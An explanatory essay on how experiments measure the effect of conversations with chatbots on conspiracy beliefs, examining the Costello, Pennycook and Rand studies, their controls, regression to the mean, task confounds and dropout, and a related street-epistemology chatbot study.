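# Measuring how much a conversation with an AI changes a person's beliefs

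## How a belief-change experiment with a chatbot is run

In a belief-change experiment, a participant rates how strongly they believe a statement, talks for a few minutes with a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT), and then rates the statement again. The researchers usually instruct the model to argue against the participant's view. Researchers have reported falls in belief of ten points or more on a 100-point scale, even for conspiracy theories, which many psychologists had thought nearly immune to counterargument.

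The fall in belief is the difference between two answers on a questionnaire. Besides talking to the chatbot, the participant describes the belief, lists the evidence for it, reads an AI's rewording of the belief, rates how strongly they hold it, and answers the same question again minutes after the chat ends. Any of these steps might shift an answer by itself or change how well the arguments work. To say how much of the change came from the conversation, a reader needs to know the procedure in some detail.

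### What the slider records

A belief here means how likely a person thinks a statement is to be true. An attitude is how favourably the person regards something, and behaviour is what the person does. One can change without the others. For example, someone may stop believing that a vaccine contains a microchip but still dislike vaccines and skip a vaccination appointment.

Researchers usually measure belief with a slider from 0 to 100. In the conspiracy experiments, 0 means "definitely false", 25 "probably false", 50 "uncertain", 75 "probably true" and 100 "definitely true". A slider can also measure attitudes. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had 304 people use one to rate the probability that a factual claim was true and how far they agreed with an opinion, before and after reading an AI's response. The slider excluded the exact midpoint so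 that everyone had to take a side.

Wu and colleagues measured change in two ways. A "belief switch" occurs when a person's rating crosses the midpoint of the scale. A "belief shift" is the distance the rating moves toward or away from the AI's position. Someone who goes from 80 to 66 has shifted 14 points without switching, while someone who goes from 55 to 45 has switched with a shift of only 10 points. The choice of measure can change the conclusion. Very confident AI responses increased shifts but were less effective at producing switches. Every trial included an AI response, so the shifts are before-and-after differences, with no comparison group that received no AI response.

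Other studies of AI persuasion measure different outcomes. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) pooled seven studies that compared language models with human persuaders. Of the twelve effect sizes, they classed ten as measures of attitudes, one of intention and one of behaviour (whether people taking a quiz complied with the persuader). Two of the ten attitude measures were actually judgements of how effective the message seemed, which they warn may overstate real persuasion. Nine of the twelve effect sizes came from a five-point scale, two from a 101-point scale and one from a yes-or-no outcome. One step on a five-point scale covers a quarter of its range, so someone whose belief shifts by ten points out of 100 might not change their answer.

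### One session, step by step

The procedure at the centre of the dispute dates from 2024. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand had American adults from an online survey panel discuss conspiracy theories with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model. Sessions in their first study averaged about 31 minutes, of which the conversation took a little over eight. The most common subject in these studies was the assassination of John F. Kennedy. Suppose one participant thinks several people plotted it.

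She first writes a few sentences, to show that she can and will answer open questions, and passes an attention check. She then rates fifteen well-known conspiracy theories and three true ones, answers questions about AI and about herself, and does an unrelated task as a distraction. Reading the fifteen theories may bring some of them to mind and make them sound more credible. Costello and colleagues raised this worry and dropped the list from their second study. The share of people who professed a conspiracy belief fell from 72.2% to 64.6%, but the researchers had also changed the wording of the next question, so either change, or something else, could explain the drop.

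Next the participant chooses a theory she finds credible and explains why. She probably chooses one that seems convincing to her that day.

The next page contains the elaboration task, a written prompt that shows the participant her own answer and asks for the evidence behind it. The first study's version also asked how she interprets this evidence "in relation to commonly accepted explanations for the same events", which invited her to weigh the theory against the official account before the chatbot had responded. The second study's prompt left this out and asked only what had led her to find the theory compelling. Either version might push a rating in either direction. Rehearsing her reasons, or putting them in writing for a stranger, could strengthen the belief. Or she may discover that she remembers little evidence for it. The supplement to the 2024 paper acknowledges that describing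 one's own thinking can introduce error into later measures of it. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), a follow-up that altered the procedure one piece at a time, explains that elaborating can prompt reflection or expose gaps in understanding, so the first rating may depend on whether it comes before or after the elaboration task.

The model then condenses her two answers into one sentence, the focal statement. The researchers instruct it to state the belief as a plain assertion, without calling it a conspiracy theory or including the evidence for it. The statement tends to include some evidence anyway. If it reads "several people plotted Kennedy's death, as the number of gunshots shows", the chatbot may convince her that she was wrong about the gunshots, and she may lower her rating while believing in the plot as firmly as before. She also says whether the statement is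 accurate, and the researchers exclude people who say it isn't. In the second study, about nine in ten people said theirs was accurate.

She then gives her first rating. Giving a number may itself affect her later rating, because she may want to stay consistent with it or may take the repeated question as a hint that her answer should have changed. In the second study, she would also have rated how important the theory is to her view of the world. The analysis includes only people whose first rating is 50 or higher, which makes sense for a study of believers but has a statistical side effect that I discuss below.

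Researchers then randomly assign each participant to a persuasive or a control conversation. In the first study, 60% of participants had the persuasive conversation, and 40% talked with the same AI about an unrelated topic: the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs. The AI argued with participants about cats and dogs so that some of the control group also met with disagreement. Results did not differ significantly between the three topics, and Costello and colleagues pooled them.

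In the persuasive conversation, the model receives the focal statement, the participant's rating, and an instruction to "very effectively persuade" her out of the belief. The chat opens with the reasons she wrote earlier, as though she had just typed them. Three rounds follow, and the model's replies often run to hundreds of words. She knows that she is talking to an AI. In the 2026 experiments, the instructions also asked participants to remember that the AI was "neutral and non-judgmental", which could make its arguments seem more credible than they were.

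Right after the conversation, the participant rates the focal statement again, but the question is worded slightly differently. In the 2026 wording, the first question presents the statement as an AI's summary of her views, while the second mentions that she has now talked with the AI and recalls what "you suggested" at the outset. After eight minutes of hearing why her theory is wrong, she may guess what answer the researchers hope for.

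### The treatment effect

The simplest summary of a session is the pre-post change, which is the rating after the conversation minus the rating before it. Researchers, however, want to know the treatment effect, which is the difference between what people report after the persuasive conversation and what they would have reported without it. Each participant has two possible second ratings, Y₁ after the persuasive conversation and Y₀ after the control conversation. If a fall in the rating counts as positive, the effect on that person is Y₀ − Y₁. Researchers can observe only one of these ratings for each person, but random assignment lets them estimate the average effect. The two groups differ at the outset only by chance, so the control group's average second rating estimates what the treated group would have reported on average without the persuasive conversation.

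In a hypothetical experiment, the treated group's average rating falls from 80 to 66, and the control group's falls from 80 to 78. The treated group's rating falls 14 points, but it would have fallen 2 points anyway, so the treatment effect is 12 points. If the groups happen to start with slightly different average ratings, researchers adjust for the first rating in a regression, as Costello and colleagues did.

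Some published figures, unlike the 12-point one, come from samples without a control group. All 101 believers in the 2024 paper's supplementary sample had the persuasive conversation, so their 11-point fall is a pre-post change. The first of the two 2026 experiments compared eight versions of the persuasive procedure with one another and also had no group that chatted about something unrelated. It can show whether one version works better than another, but the fall measured for each version includes any change that would have happened anyway.

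The comparison also depends on people staying to the end. In the second 2026 experiment, about 5% of people in the persuasive conversation left before the final rating, compared with 2.4% of controls. Costello and colleagues checked how much this mattered by assuming that everyone who left had not changed their beliefs, and the estimated effect shrank by less than a point.

The size of an effect in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings spread, depends on which ratings are used to calculate the standard deviation. Admitting only believers limits the first ratings to the upper half of the scale, so they spread less. In the standard conversation of the first 2026 experiment, the standard deviation was 15.6 points before the chat and 24.6 after it. The average fall of 10.9 points is 0.70 standard deviations when divided by the earlier figure and 0.54 when divided by the average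 of the two, and Costello and colleagues report the 0.54 figure.

### Regression to the mean

One likely reason the controls in the example fall by 2 points after a chat about firefighters is regression to the mean: people selected for extreme ratings tend to give less extreme ones when asked again. A rating reflects both a settled view and passing influences, such as a documentary seen the night before or a careless movement of the slider. Among people who answer 95 today, these influences have raised more ratings than they have lowered. Most of that effect will be gone the next time they answer, so their average drops even though no one has changed their mind.

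The expected size of the drop is

expected fall = (1 − r)(x − mean)

where x is the first rating, "mean" is the average in the whole population from which the researchers selected, and r is the correlation between two ratings by the same people when nothing happens in between. The formula assumes a roughly straight-line relation between the ratings, and an average and spread that stay the same from one asking to the next. With r = 0.9, a population mean of 60 and a first rating of 80, the expected fall is 0.1 × 20 = 2 points. A less reliable question, with r = 0.7, would produce 6. People who start at 100 should fall further than people who start at 80, so a bigger drop among the firmest believers means little until one has compared them with controls who started equally high.

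In the actual experiments, the cut at 50 by itself probably accounts for only a small fall in ratings. In the first 2024 study, it removed 56 people and left 774, whose average was about 84. If those 56 had averaged 30 (a guess), the mean for everyone would have been about 80, and with r = 0.9 the expected fall would be under half a point. Participants' choice of which theory to name is also a form of selection. The control group shows the combined effect of both, so researchers don't need to know r. In the second 2026 experiment, the ratings of controls who had passed the same entry rule fell by 1.4 points.

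### What a control group leaves in

Regression to the mean affects treated and control participants alike, so subtracting the control group's fall in ratings from the treated group's removes it. The subtraction also removes the effect of a writing task that lowers everyone's rating by the same amount, but not the effect of a task that changes how effective the conversation is.

Suppose the controls' 2-point fall comes entirely from the elaboration task. Call the effect of the task alone m, the effect of the conversation alone c, and the extra effect of combining them k. Controls fall by m, and treated participants fall by m + c + k. Subtracting the controls' fall from the treated participants' fall leaves c + k, so the same observed result is compatible with very different values of c.

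| Invented average ratings, starting from 80 | After control chat | After persuasive chat | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the elaboration task (observed) | 78 | 66 | 12 |
| Without the task, if the effects merely add up (k = 0) | 80 | 68 | 12 |
| Without the task, if the task strengthens the conversation (k = 5) | 80 | 73 | 7 |

An experiment in which everyone elaborates fills in only the top row. Its 12 points are a correct estimate for people who have just written out their case, but may not hold for people who have not. A larger sample would not settle this, because it would only make the top row more precise. If k is 5, anyone who attributes the 12 points to the conversation alone has missed a task confound, which is a change caused by a task in the procedure but attributed to the conversation. The first rating raises the same problem, since committing to a number could make a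 person more open to the arguments or more stubborn.

The control group also doesn't correct for participants' guesses about what the researchers want. Participants who chat about firefighters get no hint that the researchers would welcome a lower rating, while those who chat about arguments against the theory get a strong one. Any resulting change in answers occurs almost entirely in the treated group, so it remains in the estimated treatment effect after the control group's result is subtracted.

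The elaboration task adds a further complication, because it can affect both the participant and the model. Writing out her reasons may make the participant feel a rebuttal of them more keenly. The model also receives those reasons, so it can address the gunshots instead of Kennedy theories in general. If k comes from the model's more specific rebuttals, it seems fair to count much of it toward the conversation, since people who argue with a chatbot at home also tell it why they believe what they do. If k comes from writing out the reasons, the 12 points are partly due to an exercise that few people do before they open a chat window.

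## The view that the conversation itself changes the belief

The most direct explanation for a fall in belief is that the chatbot gave the participant good reasons to doubt her theory and she accepted some of them. Costello and colleagues (2024) argue for this explanation. They suspect that earlier attempts at debunking failed because the counterevidence was too thin and too general. Committed believers often know a great deal about their theory, much of it mistaken, and can outmatch a sceptic in an argument. Two people who believe in a Kennedy plot may also rely on different evidence, so a leaflet about the gunshots won't persuade someone whose belief rests on a documentary about the autopsy. A language model can draw on a very large amount of information and answer the specific points each person raises.

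Psychologists had more often explained conspiracy beliefs by the needs they meet, such as certainty, control over one's surroundings or feeling unique. If someone holds a belief for those reasons, facts should do little to change it. Costello and colleagues therefore treat a large drop in belief after a factual conversation as evidence against this explanation, provided that the conversation caused the drop.

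### The first results

In the first 2024 study, belief in the focal statement fell 16.8 points further after the persuasive conversation than after the control conversation. The 95% interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, was 13.8 to 19.7 points. Ratings fell by 21% of their starting value among treated participants and by 1% among controls. Of the treated participants, 27% ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of controls. In the second study, the effect was 12.3 points, with a 95% interval of 10.1 to 14.7.

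Chance alone would seldom produce a 4.5-point gap between two studies of this size, and the conversations were nearly the same in both. Between the studies, the researchers dropped the opening list, reworded the questions, stopped people from pasting in text, and moved to a newer release of GPT-4 Turbo. Nobody can tell which of these changes mattered, if any, but the gap is a reason not to treat either figure as a fixed property of the conversation.

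In the first study, the researchers checked whether the AI's wording of the statement that people rated could explain the effect. For 303 participants, the chosen theory closely resembled one on the opening list, so the researchers could compare ratings of the list's own sentence instead of the AI's summary. The effect was 12.0 points, with an interval from 7.5 to 16.6, so the AI's wording can't be the whole explanation.

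Another check uses the roughly 1% of participants who named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret drug experiments. If the procedure lowered ratings regardless of what the model wrote, these ratings should have fallen too. They didn't fall significantly, and the estimated change was a rise of 6.5 points. One would expect this if people respond to evidence, because an accurate model has little evidence to offer against a true claim. But this is only weak support, because the group was tiny and the interval ran from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52.

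Most participants still leaned toward their theory after the chat. In Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, Robbie Sutton, a psychologist at the University of Kent, called the study an important step forward but disagreed that it undermines the needs account. He compared a conspiracy theory to junk food, which leaves people hungry after they eat it. His objection is about what a lower rating means for the psychology of conspiracy belief, so someone can accept it and still agree that the conversation lowered the rating.

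A harder problem for the 2024 studies is that the persuasive and control conversations differed in many ways. Participants in the persuasive conversation saw evidence against their belief, but the AI also gave that belief courteous attention and disagreed with them, and they could tell how the researchers hoped their beliefs would change. Costello and colleagues acknowledged that each conversation mixed rational argument with social cues and that they couldn't confirm which psychological process was responsible. The control group therefore shows that something about the persuasive conversation lowers belief ratings, but it can't show that the evidence does.

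### Taking out one ingredient at a time

The 2026 experiments in *Just the Facts* tested which features of the conversation reduce belief. Costello and colleagues removed or altered one feature of the standard conversation, which they call the Baseline treatment, for each of several randomly chosen groups. If belief falls less without a feature, that feature contributed to the fall. Otherwise, the feature wasn't necessary, although it might still help in a conversation that lacks something else.

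The researchers again recruited American adults online and kept only those who named a conspiracy belief and rated it at 50 or higher. Of the 3,988 entries in the first experiment, they dropped 1,828 because the person named no conspiracy belief and 96 because the first rating was below 50. Other exclusions left 1,290 people, whose first ratings averaged 82. The second experiment went from 2,082 entries to 903 people. The results therefore describe people who readily volunteer a conspiracy theory and are fairly sure of it.

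Four of the eight groups in the first experiment differed only in the instructions the model received. They completed the same tasks, gave their first rating at the same point, and read the same introduction to the chat.

| Group | Instruction to the model | People | Average fall in belief (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Persuade the user that the theory is unsupported | 333 | 10.9 (8.7 to 13.1) |
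| Just-the-Facts | Describe the evidence accurately, with no aim of persuading | 127 | 11.6 (7.9 to 15.3) |
| Concise | Persuade, as briefly as possible | 137 | 13.8 (9.6 to 18.1) |
| No Facts | Persuade without evidence or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 (1.4 to 6.3) |

The Just-the-Facts group tests whether the model needs a persuasive aim. In this group, the model's instructions were to give the main evidence, explain why each claim was true or false, and answer in detail anything the participant had raised. Ratings fell about as far as in the Baseline group. In the Concise group, the model wrote 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226, and ratings fell by at least as much. The change therefore doesn't seem to come from the length of the replies, which might tire people into agreement or impress them.

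These two groups also provide evidence on whether the chatbot's friendliness matters. Costello and colleagues had a language model rate the first message of each conversation for sixteen persuasive techniques, which they then grouped into five families. The messages in the Just-the-Facts and Concise groups scored more than a standard deviation lower than Baseline on building rapport, yet belief fell by no less. In another group, the researchers presented the exchange as a debate in which each side would try to persuade the other, and belief fell by 11.9 points. A warm, unthreatening atmosphere is apparently not essential. Ratings also did not fall detectably less when the researchers announced the AI's aim beforehand or changed how they took the first rating.

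However, an effect that was "not detectably less" could still have been considerably smaller. With about 130 people in most groups, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a loss only if it reached around 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the Baseline fall. The Just-the-Facts result is compatible with a true fall nearly 4 points smaller than Baseline's, or nearly 5 points larger. Costello and colleagues can say with some confidence that each altered version except No Facts kept at least half of the effect, but not that persuasive intent, length and rapport contribute nothing.

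The Concise result also makes it less clear that evidence is what changes people's beliefs, since one might expect less evidence to persuade less. Concise conversations contained about a third fewer factual claims than Baseline ones (17.7 against 26.2), but ratings did not fall less. Costello and colleagues suggest that persuasion depends on finding the right counterevidence, which a short reply may still contain. That is plausible, since one good answer about the gunshots could be more persuasive than five facts about the motorcade. But they haven't tested it by varying which evidence a participant receives.

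### Who seems to be speaking

Participants might also defer to the AI, whatever it writes, because they regard it as neutral or unusually knowledgeable. When Costello and colleagues pooled their second 2026 experiment with the two 2024 studies, the treatment effect was 17.4 points among people one standard deviation above the average in trust of AI, and 10.7 points among people one standard deviation below it. Trust seems to enlarge the effect, but people with little trust still changed their beliefs substantially. The researchers did not assign trust at random, so other differences between trusting and distrusting people may explain part of the gap.

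A more direct test is to change the label. *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs* describes an experiment on COVID-19 theories with 554 people and prompts adapted from the 2024 studies. Ratings fell by 7.1 points when participants' conversation partner carried an AI label and by 12.9 points when it carried a human one. Controls' ratings rose by 0.8. Special deference to machines can't explain a larger fall under the human label. (The researchers also used a prompt that made messages read as though a person had written them, so the wording as well as the label may have played a part.)

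This result does not fully fit the content view either. If only the arguments mattered, the label should make no difference, but the two groups differed by almost 6 points. Costello and colleagues cite another experiment, by Boissin and colleagues, in which people who thought they were talking to a human expert changed their beliefs about as much as people who knew it was an AI. Together, the two experiments suggest that belief can fall without deference to AI, but it remains unclear how much the apparent speaker strengthens or weakens the effect.

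### A control group and a single message

An earlier preprint by Costello and colleagues contained only an eight-group experiment, which had no control conversation. The second experiment in the 2026 paper added a control conversation. One group had the standard persuasive conversation, but with GPT-5.2, a newer OpenAI model. Another group read a single message from the model answering their stated reasons, then went straight to the second rating. The control group chatted about the same three unrelated topics as in 2024.

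| Group | First rating | Second rating | Average fall | Left before the second rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 80.5 | 65.9 | 14.6 | 18 of 354 (5.1%) |
| Single message | 80.8 | 69.1 | 11.8 | 3 of 367 (0.8%) |
| Control conversation | 80.6 | 79.2 | 1.4 | 5 of 208 (2.4%) |

The full conversation had a treatment effect of 13.2 points (interval 10.4 to 16.0), and the single message had an effect of 10.3 points (interval 7.8 to 12.9). Among people who started above the midpoint, 23% ended below it after the full conversation, compared with 17% after the single message and 1.5% of controls.

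The single message produced about 79% of the full conversation's effect, with an interval from 58% to 101%. Someone who reads one message can't raise an objection and hear it answered, has no time to warm to the chatbot, and doesn't persuade herself while typing replies. The full conversation probably adds something, but the difference of 2.9 points wasn't statistically significant. Most of the effect seems to come from reading a reply to one's own reasons, and a well-written letter from a person with the same knowledge might do much the same.

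The rise from 10.9 points in the first experiment to 14.6 in the second may not be due to the newer model. The researchers also recruited a more politically balanced sample and changed the instructions for writing the focal statement, and they did not randomly assign participants between the two experiments.

The entry rule makes some regression to the mean likely, because people who usually answer just below 50 qualify if they answer higher than usual that day, while people who usually answer just above 50 are excluded if they answer lower than usual.

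The control group in the first 2024 study shows how much selecting which ratings to count can matter. These participants rated the list of fifteen theories before and after an unrelated chat. On average, their ratings rose by 1.6 points across the whole list but fell by 3.3 points on the theories they had first rated above the midpoint.

The 2026 controls' ratings of the focal statement fell by about 1.4 points, with an interval from a rise of 1.2 to a fall of 4.2. Even a fall of 4.2 points would be less than a third of the fall after the full conversation. Regression to the mean should also lower the highest first ratings most, but controls' ratings hardly changed anywhere on the scale. Treated participants' ratings fell across nearly the whole range, including among those who started out most convinced.

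Differential attrition, or losing more people from one group than another, can undo the benefit of random assignment. For example, if the people who are hardest to persuade also find the chatbot most irritating and leave halfway through, those who stay will look more persuadable than the group as a whole. The control group would keep more of the people who are hard to persuade, because its chats irritate fewer people. Dropout was higher in the full conversation than in the other groups, and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance. Some of the dropout was technical. Five of the 18 people who left the full conversation, and three of the five who left the control chat, had never received a first message from the model. Excluding such cases, the dropout rates were 3.7% for the full conversation, 0.8% for the single message and 1.0% for controls.

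Costello and colleagues dealt with this by imputation, which means filling in missing answers under a stated assumption. They assumed the session had not changed the beliefs of the 26 people who left, and gave each a second rating equal to the first. The effect of the full conversation fell from 13.2 to 12.5 points, while the effect of the single message stayed at 10.3. The apparent advantage of the full conversation therefore shrank from 2.9 to 2.2 points.

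Assuming that the people who left didn't change their beliefs is cautious but isn't the worst case, because an angry participant might leave more convinced than before. If all 18 people who left the full conversation had gone from about 80 to 100, while the controls who left hadn't changed, the effect would still be about 11.5 points. So few people left that dropout can change the estimate by only a point or two. In the 2024 studies, dropout was 1.8% and 3.7% overall, with no significant difference between the groups.

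The choice of control topic could bias the comparison in either direction. Someone who spends eight minutes remembering how doctors dismissed her might finish with less trust in institutions and rate a cover-up as more likely, which would make the treatment effect look too large. Costello and colleagues instructed the model to keep the medical chat away from conspiracy theories and politics, and used three topics so that the result wouldn't depend on one. Because ratings in the control group as a whole barely changed, a topic could have raised them much only if something else lowered them by about as much.

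A more serious limit is that none of the three chats contradicts a belief about what happened in the world, not even the argument about cats and dogs. The control group therefore can't show how much a rating falls merely because an AI disagrees with a belief the person holds.

**The arithmetic.** Researchers can calculate a treatment effect from these ratings in two common ways, and readers sometimes worry that the answer depends on the choice. With change scores, they subtract the control group's average fall from the treated group's. With regression on the first rating, they estimate how far the second ratings differ between people who started at the same level. Let X be a group's average first rating and Y its average second rating, let T and C stand for treated and control, and let b be the number of points by which second ratings tend to increase with each extra point on the first. Then

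change scores: effect = (X_T − X_C) − (Y_T − Y_C)

regression: effect = b(X_T − X_C) − (Y_T − Y_C)

The change-score and regression estimates differ by (1 − b)(X_T − X_C). If, by chance, the treated group starts 4 points above the controls and b is 0.7, the change-score estimate of the fall will be 1.2 points larger, because it includes some of the fall that one would expect even without the conversation in a group that started unusually high. Regression removes that part and is usually more precise.

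The choice between change scores and regression can't affect a dispute about the source of the change, because with random assignment and groups of a few hundred, the starting averages rarely differ enough to matter. In the second 2026 experiment, the treated group started 0.1 points below the controls, and the regression slope b was about 0.89. Change scores give an effect of 13.19 points, and regression gives 13.20. In *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs*, the two methods give 7.88 and 7.89 for the AI-labelled conversation.

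### When the model may not use evidence

The No Facts group comes closest to showing what disagreement does without evidence. The model still had to try to talk the participant out of her theory and make clear that it thought the theory was false, but it could not use counterevidence, alternative explanations or any appeal to reason. It used stories and appeals to feeling instead. It told a person who believed in a UFO cover-up that mysteries grow in the telling, like childhood tales of hidden treasure, and it asked a person who blamed the government for 9/11 to think of the families' grief.

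Costello and colleagues checked how well the model followed the instruction. Its No Facts conversations contained fewer than one specific factual claim on average, compared with about 13 in the other groups. They averaged 829 words, more than the Concise conversations, and scored the same as Baseline on rapport, so brevity and coldness are poor explanations for the weak result.

Ratings in the No Facts group fell by 3.8 points, about a third of the Baseline fall, though the data are compatible with anything from 1% to 72%. Some of both falls would presumably have happened without any persuasion. Ratings among the second experiment's controls fell by 1.4 points. Subtracting that from each fall leaves 2.4 points for No Facts and 9.5 for Baseline, so the No Facts fall is about a quarter of the Baseline fall. This correction is rough because the controls came from a different sample. Only 6%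 of No Facts participants who started above the midpoint ended below it, compared with 17% in the Baseline group.

This is the best evidence for the view that the content of the conversation changes the belief. Both groups described their theory, wrote out their evidence, and rated an AI's summary before and after three rounds of chat. The model openly disagreed with participants in both groups, so they could guess equally well which answer the researchers hoped for. If those shared steps produced most of the change by themselves, the groups should have ended up close together, but they ended 7 points apart, with an interval from 3 to 11.

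Other evidence in the 2026 paper points the same way but is weaker. Across conversations, ratings fell further when the model's first message relied more on facts and rebuttals or on sources and experts, but not when it relied more on rapport, stories or empathy. But the model wrote that message in reply to the participant, and people with specific, checkable theories may both prompt the model to use more facts and be easier to persuade. Participants also explained why they had or hadn't found the AI persuasive. About 35% of explanations outside the No Facts group mentioned the AI's evidence or logic, compared with 5% within it. However, people don't always know why they changed an answer, and those whose ratings had fallen were asked a question that assumed they had found something persuasive.

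It's less clear which part of the content matters. The No Facts instruction removed facts, reasoning and sources together, and Costello and colleagues accept that "facts" here stands for several features. The instruction also made the conversations stranger. In the No Facts group, 24% of explanations included a complaint that the AI was off topic or superficial, compared with 4% elsewhere. A person who asks about the gunshots and receives a reflection on storytelling may conclude that the chatbot has no answer. Some of the gap between the groups could come from that disappointment, in which case the No Facts result understates how much a fluent conversation without evidence could change beliefs.

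The remaining 3.8 points don't measure the effect of the procedure alone either, because the conversations still contained some reasoning. The model asked one participant, who believed that an ancient group controls society, to think about how hard it is for a few friends to keep a secret, and then to imagine a worldwide group keeping one for centuries. This is a fairly good argument, and the participant's rating fell from 75 to 50.

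The comparison also leaves open whether the written elaboration task makes evidence more effective. If it does, it would increase the fall in belief in the Baseline condition but hardly affect the fall in the No Facts condition, where the model offered so little rebuttal. Part of the 7-point gap could therefore still come from the task.

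## The view that the surrounding tasks produce part of the change

People can change their minds while explaining themselves, even if nobody argues with them. In the conspiracy experiments, participants write about their theories before and during the chat, so their own writing may cause some of the change that researchers credit to the AI's arguments. Psychologists had reasons to expect such an effect long before language models, though their findings on its direction are mixed.

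### Explaining, taking a side and thinking it over

Most people believe they understand how things work in more detail than they do. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. In their procedure, as *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes it, participants rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood how 48 items work, such as a zipper or a can opener. They then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them, tried to answer a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again. Their ratings were lower than at the start.

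Something similar could happen to a woman who believes that several people plotted Kennedy's death. She has probably never had to explain who recruited the gunmen or how everyone involved kept quiet for sixty years. When she tries to write it down, she may notice the gaps and become less sure, even without talking to a chatbot. However, Rozenblit and Keil found that people overestimate their understanding of mechanisms more than their understanding of stories such as film plots. The effect may therefore be weaker for conspiracy theories, which have a good deal in common with stories.

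Philip Fernbach and colleagues applied the idea to politics in *Political extremism is supported by an illusion of understanding* (2013). They found that people's views on a policy became more moderate after they were asked to explain in detail how it would work, but not when they were asked to list reasons for their preference instead. This matters for the elaboration task in the conspiracy experiments, because answering a prompt for evidence is more like listing reasons than giving a causal explanation.

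The political result has also replicated poorly. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, ran three close, preregistered replications, and none of the key effects was statistically significant. FORRT's online atlas of replications, under *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, also lists a failed replication by Walker and colleagues (2023) and no successful ones. People may well discover that they can't explain something and still not change their opinion of it.

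Another mechanism is self-persuasion, in which people believe something more strongly because they have argued for it. Daryl Bem's self-perception theory offers one explanation. People partly work out what they think by observing what they do, so someone who has just defended a position may conclude that she holds it. The direction of the change depends on which side she argues. In the elaboration task, a believer writes in favour of her theory, which should strengthen her belief. Typing "fair point" to the chatbot later should weaken it.

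Just thinking about a subject may change a person's attitude toward it. In 1978 the social psychologist Abraham Tesser reviewed experiments in which people who already leaned one way thought briefly about a subject, with no new information, and often became more extreme. He suggested that people mostly call up thoughts that fit their existing view and reinterpret the ones that don't. Because of this "mere thought effect", someone who rates their belief in a Kennedy assassination plot at 80 might rate it at 84 after thinking about it for five minutes. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Extreme Political Attitudes May Stem From an Illusion of Understanding*, Fernbach called his own finding a rare exception to the many psychological processes that make people more extreme.

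### Why the direction of the bias is unknown

The surrounding tasks can make the chatbot's effect look larger or smaller than it is. The bias depends on whether the task lowers or raises the belief, whether the researchers take the first rating before or after the task, and whether the task's effect lasts until the second rating. Without a control group, the possibilities are as follows.

| Effect of the written task on belief | First rating after the task | First rating before the task |
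|---|---|---|
| Drop that lasts | Pre-post fall is accurate | Pre-post fall is too large |
| Rise that lasts | Pre-post fall is accurate | Pre-post fall is too small |
| Drop that soon wears off | Pre-post fall is too small | Little distortion |
| Rise that soon wears off | Pre-post fall is too large | Little distortion |

Costello and colleagues normally took the first rating after the elaboration task, so they should worry about the task briefly raising confidence. A participant might write out her case, feel surer than usual, and answer 85 instead of 80, then drift back to 80 during the chat whatever the AI writes. Critics might first think of the illusion of explanatory depth, in which trying to explain something lowers a person's confidence that she understands it. In this order, that drop would come before the first rating, so it would not inflate the measured fall. If she recovered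 her confidence during the chat, the conversation's effect would look smaller than it was.

A control conversation accounts for the drift, because participants in the control group also write out their evidence. Their ratings barely fell in the second 2026 experiment, which suggests that little of the writing's effect wore off after the first rating. If the elaboration task produces a large share of the treatment effect, it must do so by making the AI's arguments more persuasive. The task could also make them less persuasive, since a participant who has written out her case may feel bound to defend it.

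### A chatbot that asks questions

In *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks*, Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024) tried to change conspiracy beliefs without giving people any facts. Street epistemologists talk with people about how they arrived at their beliefs and whether that route is reliable. These conversations take a long time, so nobody had tested the method on a large representative sample. Meyer and colleagues tested some of its techniques separately, with a chatbot and with simple writing tasks.

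In April 2024 the researchers surveyed 2,036 people in the United States, with quotas to match the population on age, sex, race, income and education. Participants rated their agreement with seven conspiracy theories from 0 to 10. The list in *Conspiracy theory question wording*, an appendix to the essay, includes a plot to kill Kennedy, the murder of Jeffrey Epstein and a secret scheme involving Taylor Swift and the 2024 election. From the theories each person had rated 6 or above, the researchers picked the one rated closest to 8. They wanted believers who still had some doubts, and they describe the target range as 6 to 9, although the range in their methods section also includes 10.

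They then assigned people at random to one of three tasks. Some listed all the factors that supported their endorsement of the theory, "going from the most important to the least important". Others wrote down their reservations about it. The rest spent about five minutes with Chip, a chatbot built on GPT-4, which asked about both the supporting factors and the reservations. A separate quarter of the participants, also chosen at random, wrote down their reservations about a belief about food, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism. Everyone rated the statement again immediately afterwards.

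Ratings fell significantly in all four groups, and no two groups differed significantly. Participants who only explained why they believed a conspiracy theory lowered their ratings about as much as those who talked to the chatbot, and ratings fell about as much for beliefs about food as for conspiracy beliefs. This looks like strong evidence that the surrounding tasks produce much of the change.

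Every group had a task. Nobody rated a statement, did something unrelated, and rated it again, so regression to the mean could explain part or even all of the fall in every group. Ratings fell by about 0.4 points on the 0-to-10 scale in the group that listed reasons, the chatbot group and the food group, and by about 0.65 in the group that listed reservations, according to a rough calculation from the essay's published regression and the make-up of its sample. If the average person rates the chosen theories at 5, and two ratings by the same people correlate at 0.9 (both numbers are guesses), people who first answered 8 would be expected to fall by 0.3 with no task. If the correlation were 0.8, they would be expected to fall by 0.6.

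Regression to the mean could equally explain two further findings that Meyer and colleagues read as facts about who is open to reflection. Ratings did not fall significantly among people who said it was extremely important to them that their view was accurate. These people may have firmer opinions and give steadier answers, which leaves less room for regression. Ratings also did not fall significantly among the third of participants most inclined to see conspiracies everywhere. Their usual ratings are presumably higher, so an answer of 8 is less unusual for them and would be expected to fall less. The study's design doesn't support Meyer and colleagues' claim that all the interventions caused people to reduce their beliefs.

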